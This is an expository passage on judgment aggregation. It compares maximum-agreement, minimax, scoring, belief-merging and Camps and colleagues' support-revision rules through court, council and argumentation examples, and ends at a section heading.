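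To apply the rule, the clerk needs only the totals for each proposition. Let the margin of a proposition be the number of voters who approve it minus the number who don't. An outcome that accepts nothing agrees with every unticked box, and accepting a proposition changes the number of agreements by that proposition's margin. Without a consistency constraint, the best outcome accepts every proposition with a positive margin, which is the propositionwise majority outcome. The rule therefore returns the majority outcome whenever it is consistent, as it always is under the conditions of Endriss's theorem. Otherwise, the rule reaches consistency by overruling the majorities whose margins, ignoring signs, add up to the least.

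Like premise voting, the rule escapes the impossibility theorems because its answer on r can depend on how many voters approve p.

### A council with money for two projects

Endriss applies the rule to the council that judges three projects and can afford two. The votes in his paper differ slightly from those given earlier, with two councillors casting (1,1,0) and none casting (0,1,1). The school gets four of the five votes and the other two projects get three each. Funding all three would match ten answers but exceed the budget.

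| | Ballot | Matches with (1,1,0) | Matches with (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | (1,1,0) | 3 | 1 |
| Councillor 2 | (0,0,1) | 0 | 2 |
| Councillor 3 | (1,0,1) | 1 | 3 |
| Councillor 4 | (1,1,0) | 3 | 1 |
| Councillor 5 | (1,1,1) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 9 |

The two outcomes tie, ahead of funding the school alone, which matches eight answers. As a reason to choose (1,0,1), Endriss suggests that (1,1,0) would go against councillor 2 on every project. This doesn't affect the tie, because the rule adds up agreement regardless of whose it is.

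### Approval voting as a special case

Suppose the constraint is that exactly one item wins. The outcomes "only x" and "only y" give different answers on x and y and the same answer on everything else. A ballot that approves x but not y matches "only x" on both items and "only y" on neither, so choosing x instead of y raises that ballot's agreement by 2. A ballot that approves y but not x lowers it by 2, and a ballot that approves both or neither makes no difference. If n(x) and n(y) are the numbers of approvals, x therefore leads y by

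2(n(x) − n(y)).

The item with the most approvals wins, so the maximum-agreement rule is ordinary approval voting. The same argument works for swapping one committee member for another, so when the committee must have exactly k members, the k candidates with the most approvals win. Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues note this result in *Multiple Referenda and Multiwinner Elections Using Hamming Distances* (2015).

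If the constraint allows at most one winner instead of requiring exactly one, the outcome with no winner is also available, and a candidate beats it only if more voters approve of that candidate than don't. With approvals of 45, 40 and 30 per cent, the first candidate wins if the post must be filled, but nobody wins if it can stay vacant.

A voter who approves two candidates for a single post casts a ballot that breaks the "one winner" constraint. Election officials don't discard such ballots, because the voter means that either candidate is acceptable, not that both should hold the post. Approval voting therefore already aggregates ballots that violate the constraint on the outcome.

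Endriss represents an approval ballot in another way, as a ranking with two levels. The propositions are then comparisons, such as "x is at least as good as y", and the ballot is consistent. But counting agreement on these comparisons no longer gives approval voting. If the outcome must place one winner above all the others, with the others tied, each approval has a weight proportional to the number of candidates the voter didn't approve. With three candidates, someone who approves one has twice the influence of someone who approves two. For voters who submit full rankings, Endriss proves that the same count elects the Borda winner. If the outcome must be a full ranking, the count becomes the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters.

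### The five judges

In the contract case, four outcomes meet the constraint:

| | Ballot | 111 | 100 | 010 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | (1,1,1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | (1,0,0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Judge 3 | (0,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge 4 | (1,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 5 | (1,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Three outcomes tie, and one of them makes the defendant liable. The ballots of judges 4 and 5 each differ by one answer from every tied outcome, so they add equally to all three totals. Without those two ballots, the totals are 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the same three outcomes tie.

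This holds for any number of such ballots. Let x, y, z and u be the numbers of judges who cast (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), and suppose that everyone else casts (1,1,0). Then 111 beats 100 exactly when

x > y + u,

and it beats 010 exactly when x > z + u. The number of (1,1,0) ballots drops out. The court finds the defendant liable if the judges who vote consistently for liability outnumber the consistent judges who reject q, and also outnumber those who reject p.

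The rule thus falls between conclusion voting and premise voting, each of which uses only part of the ballot. With these five types of ballot, maximum agreement makes the defendant liable whenever conclusion voting does, and premise voting makes the defendant liable whenever maximum agreement does. If 42 per cent of the judges cast (1,1,1) and 29 per cent cast each of (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), maximum agreement makes the defendant liable although 58 per cent of the judges vote against liability.

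### Counting only the approvals

So far an unticked box has counted as a rejection. *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) studies voters who can accept, reject or abstain. In its version of the rule, an outcome's score is the sum, over all its answers, of the number of voters who expressly gave that answer. If an unticked box means "no opinion" and the form has no box for rejection, voters can't expressly reject anything, so only approvals count.

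The five judges made nine ticks: four for p, four for q and one for r. The outcome 111 agrees with all nine, 100 and 010 agree with four each, and 000 agrees with none. This breaks the tie, and the defendant is liable.

This count favours accepting more propositions. Adding a proposition to an outcome cannot lower its score, so a consistent outcome cannot beat a larger consistent outcome that contains it. In the contract case, 111 contains every other consistent outcome, so no set of ballots can make an acquittal the sole winner. If four judges leave their ballots blank because they reject everything, and the fifth ticks only r, the court still finds the defendant liable.

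An organiser might compromise by giving each unticked box a weight λ between 0 and 1, and each tick a weight of 1. Accepting a proposition adds its approvals and subtracts λ for every voter who left it blank. For the five judges, 111 scores 9 − 6λ and 100 scores 4 − λ, so liability leads by 5(1 − λ). The two outcomes tie at λ = 1, and any smaller weight favours liability. Without a constraint, a weight of one-half would accept any proposition that more than a third of voters approve.

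The bias disappears when every acceptable outcome contains the same number of items, so both counts give the same result when a group elects one person or a committee of exactly k members. The bias returns if the group may choose fewer. For example, a council that can afford two projects would fund two under the approvals-only count even if each had only one supporter, while the full count would fund neither.

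### Which majorities to overrule

When the majority outcome is inconsistent, maximum agreement is only one way of staying close to it. Endriss describes several others:

- Max-set keeps every consistent outcome whose set of respected majorities cannot grow without breaking the constraint.
- Max-num respects as many majorities as possible and ignores their size.
- The greedy rule takes the majorities from strongest to weakest and adopts each one that fits with those already adopted.

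All of these rules leave the five judges with the same three-way tie. Lang and colleagues give an example with 17 voters where the rules give different outcomes. It has five propositions, A to E. D can be true only if C is, and if C is true along with A or B, D must be true. E is independent of the others. Six voters cast (1,1,1,1,1), four cast (1,1,0,0,1) and seven cast (0,0,1,0,0).

C has 13 votes, A, B and E have 10 each, and D has 6. The majority outcome is (1,1,1,0,1), which breaks the constraint because A and C require D. The results are as follows, with minimax, which looks at the worst-off voter, added for comparison:

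| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Maximum agreement | 11111 |
| Max-num | 11111 or 11001 |
| Max-set | 11111, 11001 or 00101 |
| Greedy | 00101 |
| Minimax | Seven outcomes tie, including 00101 |

The greedy rule first accepts C, then rejects D by 11 votes to 6, and after that it can no longer accept A or B. Maximum agreement selects the consistent outcome for which the overruled majorities have the smallest total margin. Accepting D overrules one majority with a margin of 5, whereas rejecting A and B overrules two majorities with margins of 3 each, for a total of 6. D therefore passes with the support of only six voters.

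This result depends on B being on the ballot. Without B, rejecting A would reduce agreement by only 3, and maximum agreement would give the same outcome as the greedy rule. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore strengthen one side by adding a proposition that tends to be accepted or rejected together with another.

Maximizing agreement with the ballots can even mean rejecting a proposition that every voter accepts. In an example from Everaere and colleagues, three voters all accept a. They also vote on four groups of three propositions. Each group has its own b and c and the statement "if a, then not both b and c". In each group every voter rejects a different proposition, so each proposition passes by two votes to one. Accepting a means overruling one of these majorities in every group, for a net loss of one agreement per group and four in total. Rejecting a loses only the three voters'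 agreement on a, so the rule rejects it.

The greedy rule would keep a, because consistent voters can never unanimously accept statements that conflict. But if inconsistent ballots are allowed, all five judges could cast (1,1,0), and any consistent verdict would then have to overrule a unanimous answer.

Everaere and colleagues also give a statistical reason for adding up agreement. Suppose each voter has the same chance, above one-half, of being right on each proposition, and all answers are independent. The observed ballots are then most likely if the outcome with the most agreement is the correct one. Independence is doubtful for judges who follow the legal rule, since their answers on p and q settle their answer on r. It suits voters who consider each box separately, and they would often cast ballots like (1,1,0).

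### Protecting the worst-off voter

Minimax chooses the consistent outcome whose largest distance from any voter's ballot is smallest. In Endriss's council, (1,1,0) is three answers away from councillor 2's ballot, while (1,0,1) is at most two away from any ballot. Minimax would therefore break the tie in favour of (1,0,1), although used on its own it would also allow (1,0,0) and (0,1,1).

Amanatidis and colleagues illustrate its appeal with five coauthors who must settle four yes-no questions about their paper. The majority outcome goes against one coauthor on all four questions, which may be a good reason to look for a different outcome in a small group that has to keep working together.

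In a large group, minimax gives one person enormous influence. Suppose twenty voters cast (1,1,0,0) and one casts (0,0,1,1). Minimax then chooses an outcome that differs from every ballot on exactly two questions, so the one dissenter counts as much as twenty people who agree on everything. If voters may be careless, that dissenter may simply have ticked the wrong boxes. Minimax also produces many ties. In the coauthors' case, more than half of the 16 possible outcomes are equally good.

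Amanatidis and colleagues compromise by sorting the voters' distances from largest to smallest and giving the larger ones more weight. With weights in the ratio 6:4:3:2:1, the coauthors would choose (1,0,0,0) or (1,1,0,1). Each has nine disagreements in total, one more than the majority outcome, but the author who disagrees most does so on three questions instead of four.

### Scoring the answers differently

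*Scoring rules for judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2011) places many of these methods in one family. Each ballot gives a score to every proposition and to every negation, and the group adopts the consistent outcome with the highest total. If each answer on a ballot scores 1 and everything else scores 0, this is the maximum-agreement rule. The approvals-only count also belongs to this family, with a score of 1 for each tick and 0 for every negation.

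Other scores can give the premises more weight. If an answer on a premise is worth α points and an answer on the conclusion is worth 1, the five judges give 111 a score of 8α + 1 and 100 a score of 5α + 4. Liability wins if α is above 1, loses if α is below 1, and ties if the weights are equal.

Dietrich proves that, with an odd number n of consistent judges, the rule always agrees with premise voting if and only if α is greater than n − 2. Inconsistent ballots raise this threshold. With the ballots (1,1,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), each premise passes by one vote and nobody supports liability, so the rule agrees with premise voting only if α is above 3. For three consistent judges, any α above 1 is enough. Intermediate weights let a group give priority to the premises without ignoring an overwhelming vote on the conclusion.

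Scoring rules can also give different statements different quotas. If a statement needs m of n votes, each supporter adds n + 1 − m points and everyone else subtracts m, so the total is positive exactly when the statement reaches its quota. In one of Dietrich's examples, the three-judge court requires unanimity to declare the defendant not liable and a simple majority for everything else. Both premises meet their quotas, but neither verdict on liability does. The scoring rule selects the outcome that accepts both premises and holds the defendant liable, which scores 2 points, while the next-best outcomes score −1 each.

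The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Duddy and Piggins that Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice when answers depend on one another. If two judges both accept q but disagree on p, they must also disagree on "p and q", so the distance between them is 2 although they have only one real dispute. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one position into the other.

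In the three-judge court, (1,1,1) is then one step from both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), which are two steps from each other. The outcome (1,1,1) has the smallest total distance from the ballots, 2, compared with 3 for (1,0,0) or (0,1,0), so the defendant is liable.

Dietrich's "reversal scoring" treats an answer as stronger when the judge could not change it without changing others. An accepted statement scores the number of answers the judge would have to change in order to reject it and remain consistent. Judge 2, who cast (1,0,0), could reject p by changing one answer but would have to change two to reject "not r", so "not r" scores higher. Across the three judges, 100 and 010 tie for first with 9 points each, while 111 and 000 have 8 each. Both winning outcomes reject r, so the defendant is not liable. Applied to rankings, this method reproduces the Borda count.

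The same three ballots therefore produce a tie, a finding of liability or a finding of no liability, depending on how the rule measures agreement. Dietrich defines reversal scoring for consistent ballots. Applying the formula to the inconsistent ballot (1,1,0) gives all six statements a score of 1, because one change is enough to reach a consistent position that rejects any of them. Each such ballot adds three points to every outcome, so the ballots of judges 4 and 5 do not affect the result.

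### Merging sets of beliefs

Computer scientists met the same problem when combining databases, sensor readings or expert opinions that contradict one another. In belief merging, each source supplies a set of logical statements, and the merged result must satisfy an integrity constraint. The standard approach, by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, selects the positions closest to the sources among those that meet the constraint. If it measures closeness by adding up Hamming distances, it is the maximum-agreement rule applied to beliefs.

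The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sources in belief merging, unlike those in judgment aggregation, don't have to answer a common list of questions and may violate the integrity constraint. A source that violates the constraint cannot become the merged result, but its beliefs still count. Each source must, however, be logically consistent. The ballot (1,1,0) is allowed because it conflicts with the law of contract, not with logic, but a ballot that approves both p and "not p" isn't allowed.

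Belief merging can also represent abstentions naturally. If someone believes q and r but has no opinion on p, their beliefs are compatible with both (1,1,1) and (0,1,1). Their distance from an outcome is measured from the closer of the two, so an unanswered question never adds to it. If every unticked box means "no opinion", the distance is the number of ticked propositions that are false in the outcome, and merging gives the same result as counting only approvals.

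More often, only some of the blanks are abstentions. Suppose that judges 1, 2 and 3 answered every question, while judges 4 and 5 accepted both premises and skipped the conclusion. The total distances are then 4 for 111, 6 for 100, 6 for 010 and 9 for 000. Counting the two skipped answers as abstentions therefore breaks the three-way tie, and the defendant is liable.

Researchers distinguish majority operators, which minimise the total distance, from arbitration operators, which are designed to spread dissatisfaction evenly. If one outcome lies at distances of 2, 2 and 2 from three sources and another at 5, 1 and 0, both total 6, but an arbitration operator selects the first. The encyclopedia favours majority operators for judgments, on the ground that a court needs the right answer more than it needs to spread dissatisfaction evenly. This argument is weaker for a council dividing money.

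### How hard the count is

A separate count and a premise-based vote are quick to compute even on long ballots. Finding the outcome with maximum agreement can be much harder. Endriss's handbook chapter reports that this problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a computer could solve quickly if it could make a small number of calls to a device that instantly answered NP-complete questions.

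This describes the worst case, and the difficulty comes from the number of outcomes to compare. Endriss gives the example of the Borda and Kemeny rules, which both maximise agreement with the same ballots. With ten candidates, the Borda rule compares ten possible winners, while the Kemeny rule compares 3,628,800 rankings.

The contract case stays easy even with many premises. If every premise has a majority, the only serious rivals to a finding of liability are outcomes that reject the least-supported premise, so the clerk needs to make only one comparison. The clerk adds the support for that premise to the support for the conclusion, and liability wins if the sum exceeds 100 per cent.

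Minimax is NP-hard even without a constraint, although good approximate methods exist. Taking the majority on each proposition minimises the total distance when there is no constraint, but Amanatidis and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-complete if the total leaves out just the voter with the smallest distance.

### Outcomes that no voter chose

The outcome that agrees most with the ballots may not appear on any of them. Grandi and Pigozzi, in *On Compatible Multi-issue Group Decisions*, argue that this problem is separate from inconsistency. A group can reach a consistent decision that no member supports as a whole, and members may then refuse to carry it out or take responsibility for it. Grandi and Pigozzi call a rule strongly compatible if every outcome it selects matches at least one voter's ballot. A stricter version requires each outcome to match at least k ballots.

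Their example of a three-member committee shows why distance can misrepresent a voter's preferences. A voter's favourite committee may be candidates 1, 2 and 3, and their least favourite candidates 1, 2 and 4, because the first two cannot work with the fourth. The two committees share two members, so a rule based on distance treats the voter's worst outcome as close to their best.

One response is to allow only outcomes that somebody submitted. The average-voter rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Grandi, selects the ballot with the smallest total distance from all the others. It is easy to compute because it only requires comparing the ballots with one another. If every ballot is consistent, the chosen ballot's total distance is at most twice that of the best possible outcome. The distance between two ballots is never greater than the sum of their distances from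 that best outcome, so the average of the ballots' totals is at most twice the minimum, and the chosen ballot's total is no greater than that average.

When judges can cast inconsistent ballots, the ballot closest to all the others is no longer guaranteed to be consistent. For the five judges, that ballot is (1,1,0), which the court cannot adopt. The clerk therefore has to choose among the consistent ballots, which restores the tie between (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). If all five judges had cast (1,1,0), there would be no consistent ballot to choose, and the court could only adopt an outcome that no judge had submitted.

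Whether this matters depends on the decision. Two doctors who propose different treatments shouldn't settle on a mixture that neither would prescribe, because the combination may be dangerous. But if one financial expert expects four shares to rise and an equally reliable expert expects all four to fall, it is reasonable to suppose that each is right about two, even though neither believes this.

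## Revising support along the logical implications

The maximum-agreement rule selects the consistent outcome closest to the original vote totals. Camps and colleagues first revise the totals so that support for a proposition also counts towards whatever follows from it. Their method then compares the revised support for each proposition with the revised support for its negation.

### How support spreads

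The method records the support for each proposition, v(p), separately from the support for its negation, v(not p). A sum below 1 indicates missing information, and a sum above 1 indicates a contradiction. Because the method can raise support but never lower it, sums above 1 are common after it has run, even if every voter was consistent.

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), in *Dealing with the inconsistencies of judgment aggregation and social choice*, revise support using an old principle of logic that they name after the Greek philosopher Theophrastus. The principle is that a conclusion follows its weakest premise, so each implication gives its conclusion at least as much support as its least-supported premise has. If p and q together imply r, and 70 per cent of judges accept p and 55 per cent accept q, the revised support for r is at least 55 per cent.

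The organiser finds all the implications by writing the constraint as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of statements, at least one of which must be true. The legal rule in the contract case gives three clauses: "not p, or not q, or r", "p, or not r", and "q, or not r". If all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. The first clause therefore means that p and q imply r, that p and "not r" imply "not q", and that q and "not r" imply "not p".

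For any statement s, the revised support is

v′(s) = max over clauses C containing s of [ min over the other statements t in C of v(not t) ].

The minimum finds the weakest premise of each implication that leads to s, and the maximum picks the implication that gives s the most support. The list also includes the trivial clause "s, or not s", so s always keeps at least the support it already had. In the contract case, the formula becomes

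v′(p) = max( v(p), v(r) )

v′(not p) = max( v(not p), min( v(q), v(not r) ) )

v′(r) = max( v(r), min( v(p), v(q) ) )

v′(not r) = max( v(not r), v(not p), v(not q) ),

and q works like p. The clerk applies the formula again to the new numbers and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always ends, because no number ever falls and every new number is a copy of one already in the table.

Let v* be the final support. The group accepts p if v*(p) is greater than v*(not p), rejects it if v*(p) is smaller, and leaves it undecided if the two are equal. It can also require the difference to exceed a margin η before it decides. Camps and colleagues compare a margin of zero to the balance of probabilities in civil cases, and a margin close to 1 to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

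### The five judges

In the five-judge court, p, q and "not r" each start with support of 0.8, and their negations each start with 0.2. Together, p and q raise r to 0.8, p and "not r" raise "not q" to 0.8, and q and "not r" raise "not p" to 0.8. Every proposition now ties with its negation, so the court decides nothing, whereas the maximum-agreement rule gave a three-way tie.

One different ballot is enough to break the deadlock. The table shows the revised support for and against each proposition if judge 5 votes differently and the other four ballots stay the same:

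| Judge 5's ballot | p | q | r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 0.8–0.8 | 0.8–0.8 | 0.8–0.8 | Nothing decided |
| (1,1,1) | 0.8–0.6 | 0.8–0.6 | 0.8–0.6 | Both premises true, liable |
| (1,0,0) | 0.8–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.6–0.8 | p true, q false, not liable |
| (0,0,0) | 0.6–0.6 | 0.6–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | Not liable, premises undecided |

In each row, the original majorities are for p, for q and against r, and the method drops the smallest of them. The maximum-agreement rule does the same, but in the last row it allows either (1,0,0) or (0,1,0), whereas Camps and colleagues' method gives a verdict for the defendant and leaves open which premise failed.

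Camps and colleagues work through a larger court in which every ballot is consistent. The ballots (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) have shares of 30, 40, 25 and 5 per cent. Support is 0.70 for p, 0.55 for q and 0.70 for "not r", so the majority judgments are inconsistent in the usual way. After revision, p leads its negation by 0.70 to 0.55, while q and r each trail theirs by 0.55 to 0.70. The court accepts p, rejects q and finds for the defendant, provided it requires a margin of less than 0.15.

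Because the method records support for a proposition separately from support for its negation, it can also distinguish a skipped box from a rejection. If judges 4 and 5 have no opinion on r, "not r" starts with only 0.4, from judges 2 and 3. The support for r still rises to 0.8, but nothing raises "not r", "not p" or "not q" above 0.4, so the defendant is liable. If the form has no box for rejection, every negation starts at zero and stays there, so the defendant can never win.

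Camps and colleagues also consider giving p and q to two separate juries of equal size, neither of which votes on r. If no juror abstains, all the support for and against r comes from the premises, and the result is the same as under premise voting.

### What the method guarantees

The decisions satisfy the constraint for any ballots. To see why in the contract case, suppose the court accepted both premises, p and q, but rejected r, and suppose p had no more revised support than q. Since p and q imply r, the support for r would be at least v*(p), and the support for "not r" would be higher because the court rejected r. But q and "not r" imply "not p", so "not p" would have at least as much support as p, and the court could not have accepted p.

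For any ballots, the method returns the majority outcome if that outcome is consistent and decides every question. The method is also monotonic, meaning that if p gains support and nothing else changes, p's lead over "not p" cannot shrink.

The guarantee for unanimous judgments also requires every ballot to be consistent. Under that condition, if every voter accepts p, the group accepts p. For "not p" to reach full support as well, every voter would have to accept all the premises of some implication leading to "not p". No voter can do so while accepting p on a consistent ballot.

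This method preserves the three workers' unanimous opposition to the pay sacrifice. As a group, they reject it and leave the three premises undecided. In Everaere and colleagues' example, the method also keeps the unanimously accepted proposition that the maximum-agreement rule rejected, but it leaves the other twelve propositions open.

With inconsistent ballots, this protection disappears. Suppose all five judges cast (1,1,0). The statements p, q and "not r" each have support of 1, which spreads to "not p", "not q" and r. The court therefore decides nothing, even though the judges agree on every question. A consistent verdict could have matched two of the three unanimous answers.

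A sixth judge could then settle the case alone. If that judge votes (1,1,1), support for "not r" falls to five-sixths while support for p and q stays at 1, and the defendant is liable even though five of the six judges left r unticked. If the judge votes (1,0,0), the defendant is not liable. An organiser who expects many (1,1,0) ballots should find out what voters mean by them before using this method.

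### Approval combined with ranking

Voters can also be inconsistent as a group when they both rank the options and mark the ones they approve. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), in *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic*, give an example with 26 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c | a, b and c |
| 4 | b, a, c | a, b and c |
| 8 | b, a, c | b |
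| 9 | c, a, b | c |

A majority of 14 to 12 prefers a to b, and majorities of 17 to 9 prefer a to c and b to c, so the majority ranking is a, b, c, with no cycle. Yet the top-ranked option, a, is the only one that most voters disapprove of. 17 voters disapprove of a, while 17 approve of b and 18 approve of c.

The constraint here is that if x is good and y is bad, x is preferable to y. It follows that an option preferable to a good one must be good, and that an option worse than a bad one must be bad. Spreading support along these implications gives the following numbers of voters:

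| Option | Approve–disapprove | After revision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9–17 | 17–17 | 0 |
| b | 17–9 | 17–14 | 3 |
| c | 18–8 | 18–17 | 1 |

Support for judging c bad rises from 8 to 17, because 17 voters consider a bad and 17 prefer a to c. The same argument is weaker against b, since only 14 voters prefer a to b. Support for approving a also rises, because 17 voters prefer a to c and 18 approve of c, but only enough to equal the support for judging a bad. The method chooses b, which has the largest difference between support for and against approval.

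If voters submit no rankings, the preferences start with zero support and the same constraint yields plain approval voting. Approval of x and disapproval of y together imply that x is preferable to y, but this implied preference never has more support than x's own approvals, so it cannot raise them. It cannot raise the disapprovals either. The winner is therefore the option with the most approvals minus disapprovals. If a blank means "no opinion", there are no disapprovals to subtract, and if it means rejection, each additional approval also removes one disapproval. In both cases, the option with the most approvals wins.

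Other constraints lead to other voting rules. If preferences must form an order without cycles, the result is essentially the method that Markus Schulze introduced in 1997 and that the Debian software project uses. If instead one option must be preferable to all the others, and the initial support for each option is the share of voters who rank it first, the result is plurality voting.

### Choosing against the status quo

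Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014), in *Choosing by Means of Approval-Preferential Voting. The Path-Revised Approval Choice*, reach the same rule for approvals and rankings in another way. They treat approving an option as preferring it to the status quo, so every vote becomes a comparison between two options. In their main example, 100 members of an assembly consider proposals a and b. Twenty-five approve only a, 35 approve both but prefer b, and 40 disapprove of both but prefer b.

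Sixty per cent therefore approve of proposal a. But 75 per cent prefer b to a, and 65 per cent prefer the status quo to b. The rule used in Swiss referendums with several options would adopt a, because it is the only proposal with more approvals than disapprovals.

The path-revised approval choice measures each chain of preferences, or path, by its weakest step. The path from the status quo to b to a has steps of 65 and 75 per cent, so it gives the status quo 65 per cent support against a, more than the 60 per cent who approve a. Proposal b, whose best path to the status quo runs through a, also loses by 65 to 60, so neither proposal passes.

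A 2004 vote in the canton of Bern produced such a cycle. The options were an amendment by parliament, a people's amendment and the status quo. A majority approved parliament's amendment (109,812 to 102,796), and a narrow majority opposed the people's amendment (106,832 to 104,144). But a majority also preferred the people's amendment to parliament's (106,863 to 101,586). Following the paths reduces the lead of parliament's amendment over the status quo from 7,016 votes to 2,980, and moves the people's amendment from 2,688 votes behind the status quo to 31 ahead. Parliament's amendment still wins, as it does under the Swiss rule.

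The rules differ when a narrow majority prefers one option but nearly all voters approve another. Suppose 500,001 voters approve both a and b but prefer a, and 500,000 approve only b. The Swiss rule chooses a, as does preference-approval voting, which Brams and Sanver proposed in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*. When a majority approves several options, preference-approval voting elects the one that beats the others in pairwise comparisons. The path-revised choice is b, which every voter approves.

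Camps and colleagues connect this result with a view Condorcet held late in life, that electing someone surely worthy matters more than a small chance of electing the worthiest. They prove a version of this view, in which the winner's lead over the status quo is always at least as large as any losing option's lead over the winner. But the rule can ignore a unanimous preference. If all voters approve both a and b but prefer a to b, the two options tie.

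### Ties, clauses and weak links

Indecision is the most obvious drawback for a court, which has to give a verdict. Camps and colleagues acknowledge that the revision makes ties more common, because it copies the same numbers from one statement to another. Exact ties are less likely in a large group, though requiring a margin leaves more questions open. A court could treat an undecided r as a failure to prove liability, and the five judges would then find for the defendant without settling either premise. But that verdict comes from the burden of proof, and the ballots alone do not support it over the alternatives.

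The result can also depend on how the organiser writes the constraint. If the list contains both "A or B" and the redundant "A, B or C", votes against A and B count as support for C, even though the constraint does not link C to either of them. Camps and colleagues therefore allow only clauses that cannot be shortened. These correspond to the minimally inconsistent sets that determine whether majority voting can produce an inconsistent result.

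Leaving out a clause that the others imply can also change the result. Suppose that C must pass if A and B do, and that D must pass if A and C do. Three voters approve all four proposals, three approve only A, two approve only B and C, and two approve only B, so every ballot is consistent. With only these two clauses, the method accepts B and rejects D but leaves A tied at six to six. But A must fail if B passes and D fails, because the two clauses together imply that D must pass if A and B do. Once the organiser adds this implied clause, the support against A rises to seven and the method rejects A.

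Camps and colleagues solve this by including every clause that follows from the constraint and cannot be shortened, a list called the Blake canonical form. The result then does not depend on the constraint's original wording, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. For the contract case, it contains only the three clauses above and the trivial ones.

Even the complete list allows some dubious reasoning when ballots are inconsistent. Suppose that two of ten judges cast (1,1,1), four cast (1,0,1), three cast (1,0,0) and one casts (0,0,0). In the first round, q inherits support of 0.6 from r, and "not r" inherits 0.8 from "not q". In the second round, q and "not r" together raise "not p" from 0.2 to 0.6. The support for "not p" now depends on both q and its negation, which cannot both be true. The court still accepts p, by 0.9 to 0.6, but p's lead is smaller than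 the votes justify. Camps and colleagues call a similar example embarrassing, and show that the problem cannot arise in the contract case if all the judges are consistent.

The weakest-link principle is open to dispute. If 80 per cent of judges accept p and 80 per cent accept q, as few as 60 per cent may accept both, but the method gives r support of 80 per cent. In the three-judge court, it raises the support for r from one-third to two-thirds, although only one judge accepts both premises. The revised numbers therefore measure how strong an argument for a statement the group could build from its separate majorities. They don't count the voters who accept the statement, and they don't behave like probabilities.

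Taking the minimum also means that the method never adds together several majorities on the same side. In Lang and colleagues' example with 17 voters, maximum agreement overruled the eleven who reject D to keep the majorities of ten for A and for B. Camps and colleagues' method compares each majority of ten separately with the eleven, and rejects A, B and D, as the greedy rule does. This is an advantage if A and B have nearly the same meaning, since nobody can strengthen a side by adding near-copies of a proposition, but a disadvantage if they are separate pieces of evidence.

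Long chains of implications can produce a surprising winner. In Camps and colleagues' example with approvals and rankings, 40 per cent of voters approve only a and rank b above c, 30 per cent approve b and c in that order, 25 per cent approve only c and rank a above b, and 5 per cent approve a and c in that order. Preference-approval voting elects c, the only option with majority approval, at 60 per cent. But 70 per cent disapprove of b and 70 per cent prefer b to c, so the revised vote goes against c by 70 to 60. Option a wins by 60 to 55, although 55 per cent disapprove of it and 55 per cent prefer c to it. Its revised approval comes entirely from a chain in which a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is good.

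An organiser who has promised a winner with majority approval cannot use this rule. *A distance-based aggregation method for finding consensus in preference-approvals* (Albano, 2026) offers an alternative that counts every disagreement instead of only the weakest link. It selects the combination of ranking and approvals with the smallest average distance from the voters' ballots.

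## Reaching one verdict on arguments that attack each other

People in a jury room or an online debate often vote on arguments rather than propositions, and their verdict has to take into account which arguments attack others. An argument can fail because the group has no answer to an objection against it, even if the argument conflicts with nothing the group accepts.

### Attacks, defence and viewpoints

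In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks, which ignore the content of arguments and record only which ones attack which. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, use a murder case with three arguments:

- a: There is evidence that the suspect was at a party.
- b: There is evidence that the suspect was at the crime scene.
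- c: The suspect should be presumed innocent.

Arguments a and b attack each other, because the suspect cannot have been in both places, and b attacks c. Dung's definitions determine which sets of arguments a person can reasonably accept together:

- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another, or itself.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
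- A viewpoint, or preferred extension, is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

The set {c} is conflict-free but not admissible, because b attacks c and c does not attack b. The set {a,c} is admissible, because a attacks b. The murder case has two viewpoints, {a,c} and {b}.

Suppose that 100 people vote on the case:

| Voters | a: party | b: crime scene | c: innocence |
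|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Approvals | 65 | 60 | 40 |

Arguments a and b each have majority approval, so counting the votes on each argument separately accepts two arguments that attack each other. Any two majorities overlap, so some voters must have approved both, in this case 25.

### In, out or undecided

A labelling marks each argument as in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. Awad and colleagues call a labelling legal, or complete, if it follows three rules:

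- An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out.
- An argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in.
- Every other argument is undecided.

The murder case has three legal labellings. Two of them correspond to the viewpoints. In one, a and c are in and b is out, and in the other, b is in and a and c are out. In the third labelling, all three arguments are undecided.

Approval ballots fit these rules badly. If an unticked box means "out", only {a,c} and {b} are legal among the eight possible approval sets. The set {a}, for example, breaks the rules because a voter who rejects b has no reason on the form to reject c. If an unticked box means "undecided", only the blank ballot is legal, since anyone who accepts a, for example, must reject b, and the ballot can't record a rejection. A form for collecting labellings therefore needs three boxes for each argument: "in",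 "out" and "undecided". Below, an unticked box means "out" unless otherwise noted.

### Choosing the most common label

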